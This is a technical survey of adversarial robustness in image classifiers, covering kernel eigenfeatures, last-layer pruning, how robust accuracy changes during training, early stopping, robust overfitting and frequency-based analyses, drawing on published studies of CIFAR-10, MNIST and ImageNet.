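The first three rows would all pass the test for robustness, although the first feature carries no information and the third loses most of its correct answers. The almost constant first eigenvector for the MNIST digits probably resembles the first row. A feature built on a constant pattern always predicts the most common digit, and no attack can change that prediction, so its robust accuracy is about 11%.

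The criterion is more informative when accuracy under attack is low. An attack that reduces a feature's accuracy from 70% on clean images to almost zero shows that the feature is fragile. The measurements are therefore good evidence that network kernels contain useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had inferred indirectly that such features exist, and Goh had constructed them for linear models.

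The evidence that the top features are robust is weaker, because a stronger attack might have succeeded where FGSM failed, as PGD did on the network of Mądry and colleagues. For a linear feature, however, FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack. If the top features are close to linear, as the theory of evenly spread data predicts, FGSM's single step should be nearly as strong as any ℓ∞ attack on them. FGSM is more likely to miss weaknesses in strongly curved features. If those lie further down the spectrum, a better attack would increase the difference in robustness between the top and bottom features.

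Tsilivis and Kempe also computed attacks on the complete kernel classifier and used them against classifiers with fewer features. One-step attacks had almost the same effect as ten-step PGD attacks. This suggests that the weakness of FGSM matters less for these kernels than for the network of Mądry and colleagues, though the comparison did not test the single-feature attacks.

Testing features one at a time also doesn't measure their combined effect. Many weak features can add up to a strong, fragile one, as in the earlier example of 100 features. Most of the 9,900 eigenvectors outside the plots could look useless individually but together supply much of the full classifier's accuracy and fragility. Single features also become less meaningful further down the spectrum, where neighbouring eigenvalues are close together, because a slightly different set of training pictures can mix their eigenvectors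 and produce different features.

The tasks are also small, and the two attack budgets differ greatly relative to the length of the pictures. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change an MNIST picture by an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, close to a typical digit picture's length of about 9. For CIFAR-10, the largest change is about 6% of a picture's length. Mądry and colleagues showed that adversarially trained networks can withstand the MNIST budget, but a feature that fails under it could still survive a smaller attack.

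Tsilivis and Kempe kept to fairly simple architectures because the derivatives of a kernel take a lot of computation. Their results are therefore direct evidence only about the fixed kernels of simple, very wide networks on two easy tasks. They may not hold for the large networks that people use in practice.

### Keeping only the robust features

If fragile features cause the loss of robustness, removing them might restore it. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their robust accuracy on held-out pictures and built a series of classifiers from the $r$ most robust ones. They left each feature's eigenvalue unchanged. If $R$ is the set of features kept, the new classifier is simply their sum:

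$$f'_r(x)=\sum_{i\in R} f^{(i)}(x).$$

They measured clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD. They also tried computing the attacks on the complete kernel classifier. For MNIST they kept up to 30 features, and for cars and airplanes up to 14 or 30, depending on the kernel.

This brought some robustness when classifying cars and airplanes. Across the kernels, robust accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of features. All the accuracies in these plots, with and without an attack, lie between about 50% and 85%, whereas the wide two-layer networks that Tsilivis and Kempe trained on the same task ended with a robust accuracy of 0%. The features left out must therefore account for much of the fragility. But always guessing the same class scores 50% on this task under any attack, so the improvement over that baseline is modest.

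The method failed on MNIST. Clean accuracy reached roughly 80% within the first 30 features, but Tsilivis and Kempe could not reach a useful accuracy without giving up robustness. They concluded that the robust features of standard models are probably not enough for robust classification, and that something like adversarial training is needed, at least for the kernels they studied.

The conclusion is limited because each feature kept the weight that standard training would eventually give it, and a different weighting of the same features might be more robust. The experiment also selected features by measured robustness, not by eigenvalue, so it doesn't directly test whether the features with the largest eigenvalues are the robust ones. A direct test would keep only those features, which is roughly what stopping training early does.

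### Why robust features can add up to a fragile classifier

A sum of robust features can be fragile on pictures where the features disagree. If every feature gives the right answer on a picture, and no attack within the budget can change any of those answers, then no such attack can change the sign of the sum.

Suppose there are three features and three equally common kinds of picture. The table gives each feature's output multiplied by the true label, so a positive number means a correct answer. The attacker can shift each feature by at most 0.6.

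| Kind of picture | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum | Sum under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| C | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.8 |

A shift of 0.6 cannot change the sign of any of the three features. Each feature is right on two-thirds of the pictures with or without an attack, so its clean and robust accuracies are both 67%. The sum of the features is right on every picture, but its margin is only 1. If the features depend on different pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all three by 0.6 at once and lower the sum by 1.8, which is enough to change its sign. The combined classifier then has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

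The result depends on how the shifts combine. Under an ℓ2 attack, the attacker has to divide the budget among the three sets of pixels, so the largest combined shift is $0.6\sqrt3\approx1.04$, barely enough to change the answer. If the features depended on the same pixels in conflicting ways, the shifts would partly cancel.

In a kernel classifier, the gradient of the output is the sum of the gradients of its features. Tsilivis and Kempe prove that the gradient of the loss is likewise a weighted sum of the loss gradients of the individual features. An attack on the classifier follows this combined gradient, so it concentrates on the pixels to which the features are jointly most sensitive. Features that change sharply with the input can dominate the combined gradient even if they contribute little to the output on an unaltered image.

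The problem is harder with ten classes than with two. One feature can separate two classes by its sign. Two features can in principle separate ten digits, but the plane of possible outputs is then split into ten sectors with an average angle of 36°, and a small shift is enough to move a picture from one sector to the next. More features give the digits more room, but they also give the attacker more outputs to shift. The number of classes probably contributes to the different results on the two tasks, along with the much larger MNIST budget.

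The three-feature example implies that robust accuracy can drop during training as clean accuracy rises, even if every feature that training adds is robust by itself. The drop alone therefore does not show that the features fitted late are fragile, so the single-feature measurements are needed as separate evidence.

### Pruning the last layer of trained networks

Singh and colleagues tried a similar removal on trained networks of ordinary size. Their method, Robust Feature Inference, uses the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of the features of the NTK. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 512 of these outputs. They compute the covariance of the outputs over the training pictures and find its eigenvectors. For each class they keep the eigenvectors with the highest score, $\lambda(\beta\cdot u)^2$, usually as many as there are classes. They then delete the part of the last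 layer's weights that lies outside the kept directions. The network needs no further training and runs as fast as before.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after this pruning, which kept ten eigenvectors for each class. Singh and colleagues computed the attacks on the network being tested, using 40 steps of PGD under ℓ∞ and 100 under ℓ2. The "robustified" images come from Ilyas and colleagues. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images.

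| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Standard, robustified pictures | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% | 9.63% → 11.00% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Adversarial, TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

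For the standard network, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 6.75 points and raised robust accuracy under ℓ∞ by 3.33 points. The pruned network still failed on more than 95% of the pictures under attack, so the directions it kept must be fragile too. The last hidden layer is a complicated function of the picture, and a small change in the pixels can move its outputs a long way, even along directions in which they vary a lot. A large eigenvalue in that layer therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the picture.

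This result doesn't contradict Tsilivis and Kempe's measurements. The inner products of the last-layer outputs form only the part of a trained network's NTK that comes from the output weights. Tsilivis and Kempe measured the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks rather than the kernel of a trained network. Singh and colleagues chose directions by a score that includes the weights, so they did not test the ordering by eigenvalue alone.

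For adversarially trained networks, the gains from pruning are small compared with the differences between attacks. The PGD-trained network scored 42.20% against attacks computed on itself but 34.80% against attacks computed on its pruned version, so the first figure overstates its robustness by at least seven points. The gain from pruning was about one point.

Singh and colleagues report larger gains for networks whose outputs they first rescaled to make their confidence match their accuracy. With this rescaling, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack went from 42.96% to 50.08%. But rescaling all the outputs by the same factor does not change which class has the highest output, so it can only make the attack less effective, not the network more robust. Attacks computed on the unpruned network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 41.38%, slightly below the initial 42.96%, so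 most of the apparent gain comes from a weaker attack.

The attack's step size also affects measured robustness. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the standard network scored 0.03% before pruning and 9.73% after with smaller steps, compared with 1.02% and 4.35% with larger steps. Robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest score under any attack within the budget, so these runs show that it is at most 0.03% before pruning and 4.35% after.

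AutoAttack is a more demanding test that runs four attacks and counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. On four published robust networks for CIFAR-10, with ten eigenvectors kept for each class, pruning changed the reported accuracy by between −0.02 and +1.5 points. On four networks for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it added between 0.13 and 0.28 points. Some of the CIFAR-10 figures cannot be right, because two of the four networks have a higher reported accuracy under the whole set of attacks than under one attack in it, which is impossible if all the figures come from the same pictures.

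The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. When Singh and colleagues applied the same procedure one layer earlier in the PGD-trained network, robust accuracy fell from 42.20% to 36.06%. Their theory covers only a layer whose outputs feed directly into a weighted sum, and an earlier layer has nonlinear processing after it. Directions with low scores there may carry information that the later layers need to withstand an attack.

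## How robust accuracy changes as training proceeds

The fourth claim is that robust accuracy falls late in standard training while clean accuracy still rises. Attacks on single features can't settle this, because a classifier's robustness at any point in training depends on how much weight each feature has then. For two linear features, a short calculation gives robust accuracy throughout training.

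### Two features fitted at different speeds

Each input consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero: $x_1$, with variance 1, and $x_2$, with variance 0.01. The label is the sign of $x_1+10x_2$. The attacker can change the input by up to 0.3 in ℓ2 norm, but the label stays that of the original input. Since $z=10x_2$ has variance 1, both features matter equally for the label, but $x_2$ is typically ten times smaller than $x_1$.

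Early in training, the classifier has fitted only the first feature and predicts the label from the sign of $x_1$. The points $(x_1,z)$ are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, and the classifier's boundary, $x_1=0$, lies at 45° to the true boundary, $x_1+z=0$. The prediction is therefore wrong in two 45° wedges, which make up a quarter of the circle, so clean accuracy is 75%.

The attacker can shift $x_1$ by 0.3, so a correct guess survives only if $x_1$ is more than 0.3 away from zero. If $x_1$ has a positive value $u$, the guess is correct when $z>-u$, which has probability $\Phi(u)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. Counting negative values as well gives a robust accuracy of

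$$2\int_{0.3}^{\infty}\varphi(u)\,\Phi(u)\,du=1-\Phi(0.3)^2=1-0.618^2\approx 0.62 .$$

Once training has fitted both features, the output is $x_1+10x_2$ and the guess is right on every unaltered input. But the weights (1, 10) have a length of 10.05, so the attacker can shift the output by up to 0.3 × 10.05 ≈ 3.0. The output has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a guess stays correct under attack only if the output is more than 2.13 standard deviations from zero, which happens for about 3% of inputs.

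Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, write the weights under gradient descent as $w(t)=(I-e^{-t\Sigma})w_0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $w_0$ contains the weights of the true rule. This is the same exponential law as in the kernel regime, and here it gives $w_1=1-e^{-t}$ and $w_2=10(1-e^{-0.01t})$. Training has therefore fitted 90% of the first feature at $t\approx2.3$ and 90% of the second at $t\approx230$. The formula assumes a squared-error loss with $x_1+10x_2$ as the target. Training on the labels +1 and −1 instead multiplies both weights by 0.56 at every $t$, so the classifier's guesses stay the same.

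| Time | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 76% | 62% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 78% | 59% |
| 23 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 81% | 48% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 3.93 | 87% | 26% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 93% | 10% |
| 230 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 98% | 4% |
| End | 1.00 | 10.00 | 100% | 3% |

Robust accuracy stays at 62% while training fits the first feature, then falls much faster than clean accuracy rises. At $t=50$ the second feature has 39% of its final weight, but the attacker can already shift the output by 1.2, slightly more than the output's typical size of 1.1.

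The fall in robust accuracy depends on the assumption that an attack doesn't change the true label. An attack that flips the sign of $x_1+10x_2$ counts as a success here, so even the true rule has a robust accuracy of 3%. The assumption makes sense if $x_2$ stands for a faint pattern that happens to accompany airplanes, because altering the pattern doesn't turn an airplane into a car. If the rule instead defines the class, such an attack produces a member of the other class. If the attacker may only make changes that leave $x_1+10x_2$ unchanged, the first feature alone still has a robust accuracy of 62%, but the fully trained classifier reaches 100%, so robustness rises during training.

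The order in which training fits features can also differ. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, for one artificial model of image data, non-robust features dominate from the start of standard training.

### When stopping early helps

If robust accuracy falls late in training, stopping earlier should give a more robust model. Scetbon and Dohmatob worked out when this is true for linear regression with normally distributed inputs and unlimited data. They measure the mean squared difference between the prediction on the attacked input and the original target. For a budget of $\varepsilon$ it equals

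$$\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma^2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma\,\|w\|_* .$$

The first term is the error on clean inputs, and $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack, this norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. Training reduces the first term but increases the norm.

In the two-feature example, with $x_1+10x_2$ as the target and a budget of 0.3, this error starts at 2.0, when all weights are zero. It reaches its minimum of 1.46 at $t\approx1.4$ and ends at 9.1. From about $t=24$, the model does worse under attack than one that always predicts zero.

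Whether to stop early depends on the budget. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the fully trained model has the lowest error under an ℓ2 attack of any linear model if

$$\varepsilon\le\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{\|w_0\|_2}{\sqrt{w_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}w_0}} .$$

Stopping early brings no gain against attacks weaker than this limit, which is 0.08 in the example. Above a second limit, 0.89 in the example, the best linear model is the untrained one. Between the two limits, stopping at the right moment gives an error at most 1.69 times the lowest that any linear model can reach. Earlier work had shown that a ridge model is optimal against ℓ2 attacks, and the proof uses the correspondence between ridge regression and early stopping.

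Part of this benefit does not carry over to classifiers. When all features have the same variance, gradient descent fits them at the same rate, so stopping early only shrinks every weight by the same factor. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, for regression in this case, the best stopping time is exactly optimal against ℓ2 attacks. But shrinking all the weights equally never changes the sign of the output, so it would not change a classifier's accuracy, with or without an attack. A linear classifier trained on unlimited data can gain from early stopping only if gradient descent fits the features at different rates.

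Early stopping can fail badly against attacks whose size isn't measured by ℓ2 length. In one of the paper's examples, two features both have variance 1, and their true weights are 0.1 and 1. The attacker can shift the first feature by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. A model that ignores the first feature has an error of 0.036 under attack. Gradient descent fits both features at the same relative rate, so it never passes near that model, and the lowest error on its path is 0.91. As the attacker's preference for the first feature grows, the ratio between the two errors grows without limit.

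The same can happen under ℓ∞ attacks with many features of equal variance. When the features are uncorrelated, a near-optimal model against these attacks drops every feature whose weight times variance falls below a common cut-off and shrinks the others. Gradient descent, however, fits features in an order that depends only on their variance. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that giving each feature its own suitable learning rate fixes this, but choosing the rates requires knowing the attack.

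### Limited data and noisy labels

The fall in robust accuracy in the two-feature example disappears when data is unlimited and attacks are not allowed to change the true label, but it can return when data is limited. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, allow only attacks at right angles to the true weights $\theta^\star$, so the true rule is perfectly robust. Their inputs have $d$ independent features of variance 1, their targets contain no noise, and they use fewer training examples than features.

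In this setting, gradient descent converges to the shortest weight vector that fits all $n$ examples, which is the projection of $\theta^\star$ onto the span of the training inputs. If there are eight times as many features as examples and $\theta^\star$ has length 1, then in the limit of large $d$ and $n$ the projection has a component of length 1/8 along $\theta^\star$ and a perpendicular component of length 0.33. The perpendicular component does not help with prediction on new inputs, but an attacker can exploit it.

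The formula of Donhauser and colleagues gives the errors for this case at an ℓ2 budget of 0.4:

| Model | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully trained | 0.875 | 1.09 |

A model trained to the end therefore has lower error than a constant prediction on clean inputs, but higher error under attack. A ridge penalty shrinks the harmful part faster than the useful part. As the penalty decreases towards zero, the clean error keeps falling, but the error under attack falls to a minimum and then rises.

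Robustness can therefore fall as performance on clean inputs improves, even if the fragile part of the weights is useless. Seeing both changes in the car–airplane networks is weaker evidence of useful but fragile features than it seemed.

Donhauser and colleagues prove their result for the ridge penalty. Early stopping has a similar effect in their simulations, but they leave a formal proof to future work. They also tested small neural networks on pictures of the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST. To remove ambiguous pictures, they discarded any that took at least one of three networks more than 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining pictures, without attacks. Under a ten-step ℓ∞ attack, the networks were clearly more robust at their best epoch than at the end of training.

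Noise in the labels is a separate reason to stop early. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study every method that fits each noisy training target to within a distance $\delta$, not only the kernel-regime networks of Hou and colleagues. An exact fit needn't harm predictions on clean inputs, because the function can follow the noise in very narrow spikes around the training points. An attacker can move an input onto a spike. The attack therefore adds a term to the best achievable error, equal to the average of

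$$\max_{i}\,\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2 ,$$

where the maximum runs over the training points within the attacker's reach, $\xi_i$ is the noise in target $i$, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. More training data can make this term larger, because more noisy points come within reach. If $\delta$ is large enough, the fit is loose and the term does no harm. Without noise the term vanishes, so it can't explain the results of Donhauser and colleagues.

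### Measured curves

Tsilivis and Kempe measured robust accuracy throughout the training of their wide two-layer networks, on the car–airplane task and separately on MNIST. They trained the networks for 100,000 epochs using full-batch gradient descent, a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The results were almost the same across three random initializations.

At each stage they compared two sets of gradients with respect to the pixels, one from the network and one from the kernel formula for $f_t$. For two classes, the strongest one-step ℓ∞ attack on the kernel's prediction is

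$$x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big),$$

so the direction of the gradient determines the attack. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training. This is why attacks computed from the kernel worked about as well as the network's own, and both eventually drove robust accuracy on cars and airplanes to 0% at a budget of 8/255. The MNIST results, at a budget of 0.3, led to similar conclusions. For one CIFAR-10 picture, they also plotted the gradients after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 epochs. They describe the change as going from coherence to noise, as the theory predicts if robust features come first.

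Two choices by Tsilivis and Kempe helped the kernel match the network. They manually set the kernel's training time to agree with the network at epoch 1,000, and assumed that the two times were proportional. This fixes only one number, so agreement at other epochs is still a real test. They also subtracted the network's random initial output, which could affect the robustness of a network used in practice.

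These curves are the best direct evidence for the fourth claim, but they don't show how much each feature contributes to the fall in robust accuracy. Fragile features fitted late, robust features that conflict with one another, and the useless directions in Donhauser and colleagues' model would each produce such a curve.

Comparable curves for current image classifiers are hard to find because recent papers usually report attacks only on finished networks. In *CÆNL* (2026), for example, the final checkpoints of a series of normally trained classifiers each get at most one of 5,000 pictures right under attack. This matches the end of the curve but doesn't show whether the rest has the same shape.

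*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* reports accuracy at every epoch, with and without an attack, for networks that classify nodes in two citation graphs, Cora and CiteSeer, rather than images. It recommends stopping training when accuracy under attack peaks, by which point clean accuracy is already close to its final value.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tracks two modern models that recognise where a photograph was taken. Its curves start after standard training, when neither model has any robustness, and follow further training on attacked pictures. With ordinary adversarial training, one model lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy in the first three epochs, and its robust score later peaked at 56.1%. This shows that regaining robustness can reduce clean accuracy, but not when the models lost robustness during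 standard training.

### Early layers and natural corruptions

Yang and colleagues studied natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, instead of adversarial attacks. They passed clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures through a network and compared the responses of each layer. The two sets of responses became less similar during training in the first layers, but the deeper layers showed no such trend.

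They then tried two ways to keep the first layers in their early state. One froze these layers at an early epoch while the rest of the network continued to train. The other trained all the layers for a while, then reset the first ones to an earlier state and let them change only slowly. They tested both on ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the test pictures, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with resetting.

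The title of Yang and colleagues' paper says that robustness "emerges early", but one of their own checks casts doubt on this. If the first layers learned something robust in the first few epochs, freezing them after those epochs should work better than freezing them before training begins. Instead, accuracy on corrupted pictures declined slightly as Yang and colleagues moved the freezing point from epoch 0 to epoch 40 for a ResNet-18 on a 100-class version of the task. At epoch 0 the layers still have their random starting weights, so layers that had learned nothing did at least as well as layers with some training. The choice of saved state also made little difference to resetting, which beat the baseline for every state from epoch 0 to epoch 30.

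The gain therefore seems to come from preventing the first layers from adapting closely to clean pictures, not from preserving what they had learned. The layer comparison doesn't contradict this, because it measures how similarly a layer responds to clean and blurred pictures, and a layer could score well without being useful if it discarded most of the picture.

This differs from the order Tsilivis and Kempe describe, in which training fits robust and useful features first. It also involves a process that cannot occur in the kernel regime, because the hidden layers of a very wide network barely change there.

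### Robust overfitting is a different decline

Robust accuracy can also fall late in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their table reports errors, converted below to robust accuracies at the best epoch and at the end of training. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 128/255 under ℓ2, except for ImageNet, where they are 4/255 and 76/255. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

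| Data | ℓ∞, best epoch | ℓ∞, end | ℓ2, best epoch | ℓ2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The best robust accuracy has since risen. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists adversarially trained networks that reach up to 64% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at the same ℓ∞ budgets and under the stronger AutoAttack.

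On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations peaked shortly after epoch 100, when Rice and colleagues first reduced the learning rate. Reducing it more gradually smoothed the curve and lowered the peak, but robust accuracy still declined afterward. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. None of the remedies they tried individually, including weight penalties and altered training images, beat stopping early. Holding out 1,000 training images was enough to choose the stopping point, and gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best epoch.

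Robust accuracy follows a similar curve in adversarial and standard training, but the causes differ. Late in adversarial training, the network keeps improving on attacked training pictures while getting worse on attacked test pictures, so it has learned defences that don't generalise. Standard training doesn't reward robustness, even on the training pictures. In the two-feature example, robust accuracy falls even with unlimited data, where training and test performance are the same.

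More data should therefore reduce robust overfitting, but it need not stop robust accuracy from falling during standard training. Rice and colleagues found some support for the first prediction. When they added 500,000 images with machine-made labels, they no longer saw severe overfitting, although robust accuracy fluctuated considerably between epochs.

Donhauser and colleagues also use "robust overfitting" for declines in models trained without attacks. "Catastrophic overfitting" is a different phenomenon, in which a network trained against FGSM suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

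A network can fit the attacked training pictures almost perfectly without robust overfitting. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) construct such networks in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* and prove that they perform well on attacked test pictures, provided that the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is small enough. The proof establishes that these networks exist, but not whether gradient descent would find them.

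## Frequency in the picture is not frequency in the function

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first, where frequency means how fast a classifier's output varies with its input (function frequency). Coarse shapes and fine detail differ in image frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across a picture. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, warn that researchers widely confuse the two, and point out that "low frequencies first" is a claim about function frequency that need not hold for image frequency. Tsilivis and Kempe describe the pixel gradients of their networks as going from coherence to noise during training. Explaining this change by saying that spectral bias makes networks learn coarse shapes first and fragile fine detail later confuses the two kinds of frequency.

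Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) confuse the two kinds of frequency in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*. They gave adversarially trained networks a filter that favours the coarse parts of the internal feature maps, and cited the frequency principle of Xu and colleagues in support. That principle describes the function a network computes, not patterns across a feature map. Bu and colleagues also narrow the filter as training proceeds, so the network concentrates on coarse patterns last, not first. The filter raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 47.42% to 49.26%, but the frequency principle doesn't explain the gain.

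### A smooth function of fine texture, and the reverse

Suppose a classifier for 32 × 32 grey images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, uses a checkerboard of one-pixel squares. It adds up the pixels on the white squares, subtracts those on the black squares and classifies the image by the sign of the result. The checkerboard has the highest image frequency the grid can represent. But the score is a weighted sum of pixels, so it is a linear function of the image, and only a constant function has a lower frequency.

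Another classifier uses only a picture's average brightness and switches between "car" and "airplane" each time that average rises by 2/255. Average brightness is the zero-frequency component of the picture, but the classifier's function has a very high frequency because its output flips over such small changes in brightness.

The table compares both with a plain brightness threshold. Its values are for a typical picture, assumed to have an average brightness 0.1 away from the threshold and a checkerboard score of 0.1 when the score's weights are scaled to length 1.

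| Classifier | Image frequency | Function frequency | ℓ2 change that flips a typical picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness threshold | Lowest | Low | 3.2 |
| Checkerboard sign | Highest | Low | 0.1 |
| Brightness stripes | Lowest | High | At most 0.13 |

The checkerboard and striped classifiers are both fragile at the usual budget of 0.5, for different reasons. The checkerboard classifier is fragile because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, which keeps its score close to zero. The striped classifier is fragile because its decision boundaries are close together. Both features have small kernel eigenvalues. The checkerboard feature's eigenvalue is small because the pictures vary little along the checkerboard, and the striped feature's is small because eigenvalues fall as the frequency of the function rises.

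### What adversarial training gains and loses

Fourier analysis represents a picture as a sum of waves of different image frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added single waves of ℓ2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 test pictures and recorded how often each network misclassified them. A network with standard training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust at higher frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. When the researchers added random noise of length 8 containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

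They also tested the networks on common corruptions and averaged the results over five levels of severity. Noise, blur and pixelation mostly affect high image frequencies, while fog and contrast changes affect low ones.

| Test pictures | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
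| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |

Fog is the only corruption on which adversarial training reduced accuracy more than it did on unaltered pictures. The evidence for a loss at low frequencies therefore comes more from the single-wave and noise tests than from the corruptions.

Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not guarantee protection against it either. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

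These tests use random or natural changes, most of them much larger than an attacker's usual budget. Yin and colleagues also examined PGD perturbations. Those against the standard network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they have relatively more fine detail than photographs, which are concentrated at low frequencies. Those against the adversarially trained network had a spectrum like that of photographs. Filtering out fine detail would probably not stop attacks, because the standard network is also sensitive at lower frequencies.

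Fine detail can still be useful. On ImageNet, networks given only the high-frequency part of each picture, which is almost invisible to people, reached 50% accuracy. This result fits the idea that some features are useful but fragile, though it does not show when a network learns them.

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, compared the frequencies a network needs with those an attack uses. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they found a sparse mask over its frequencies that preserved the correct answer, and another that preserved the wrong answer on the attacked version. The cosine similarity of the two masks averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3, though some similarity is inevitable because the masks have no negative entries. They also found a correlation above 0.6 for all three attacks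 using a separate measure that allows for nonlinear relationships.

### The frequencies of attacks depend on the data

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, repeated this kind of analysis on several data sets, mostly with ResNet-18. They divided image frequencies into 64 steps and restricted a PGD attack to one step at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against standard networks and low-frequency attacks against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum.

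The restriction to one frequency is not exact under ℓ∞, because taking the sign of every pixel's gradient moves some of the perturbation into other frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found similar behaviour under ℓ2, where the restriction is exact.

They also removed 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from the training pictures, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network can do well with little coarse information, which may be why attacks on it contain so much fine detail.

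*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) partly supports the claim that the data sets differ. In its tests, a standard vision transformer on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 model did, but more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models, one of which was adversarially trained.

### Does a preference for coarse patterns make a network robust?

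*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 design and different training methods. It measured low-frequency bias by removing high frequencies from the test pictures and dividing the remaining accuracy by clean accuracy. It averaged this ratio over four filters that kept the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum. High-frequency bias is the same measure with the low frequencies removed.

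Across all 48 networks, those with a stronger low-frequency bias tended to be more robust to PGD. This bias had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on ordinary test pictures, corrupted pictures, or sketches and other renditions. Networks with a stronger high-frequency bias tended to be less adversarially robust but more accurate on the other tests. Even so, the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only about 9% of pictures containing only high frequencies.

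Adversarially trained networks account for much of the correlation between low-frequency bias and robustness. They are the most robust networks in the collection and have almost no high-frequency bias, so the correlation could come from their training method rather than from the bias. Among these networks, robustness rose with low-frequency bias up to a point, then declined. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore don't claim that the bias causes robustness.

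Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with ImageNet networks from an earlier study of brain guidance, which had made networks more robust by training them to imitate recordings of human brain activity. The gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of attack energy below 3.5 cycles per image, and 0.98 with the share in a middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles.

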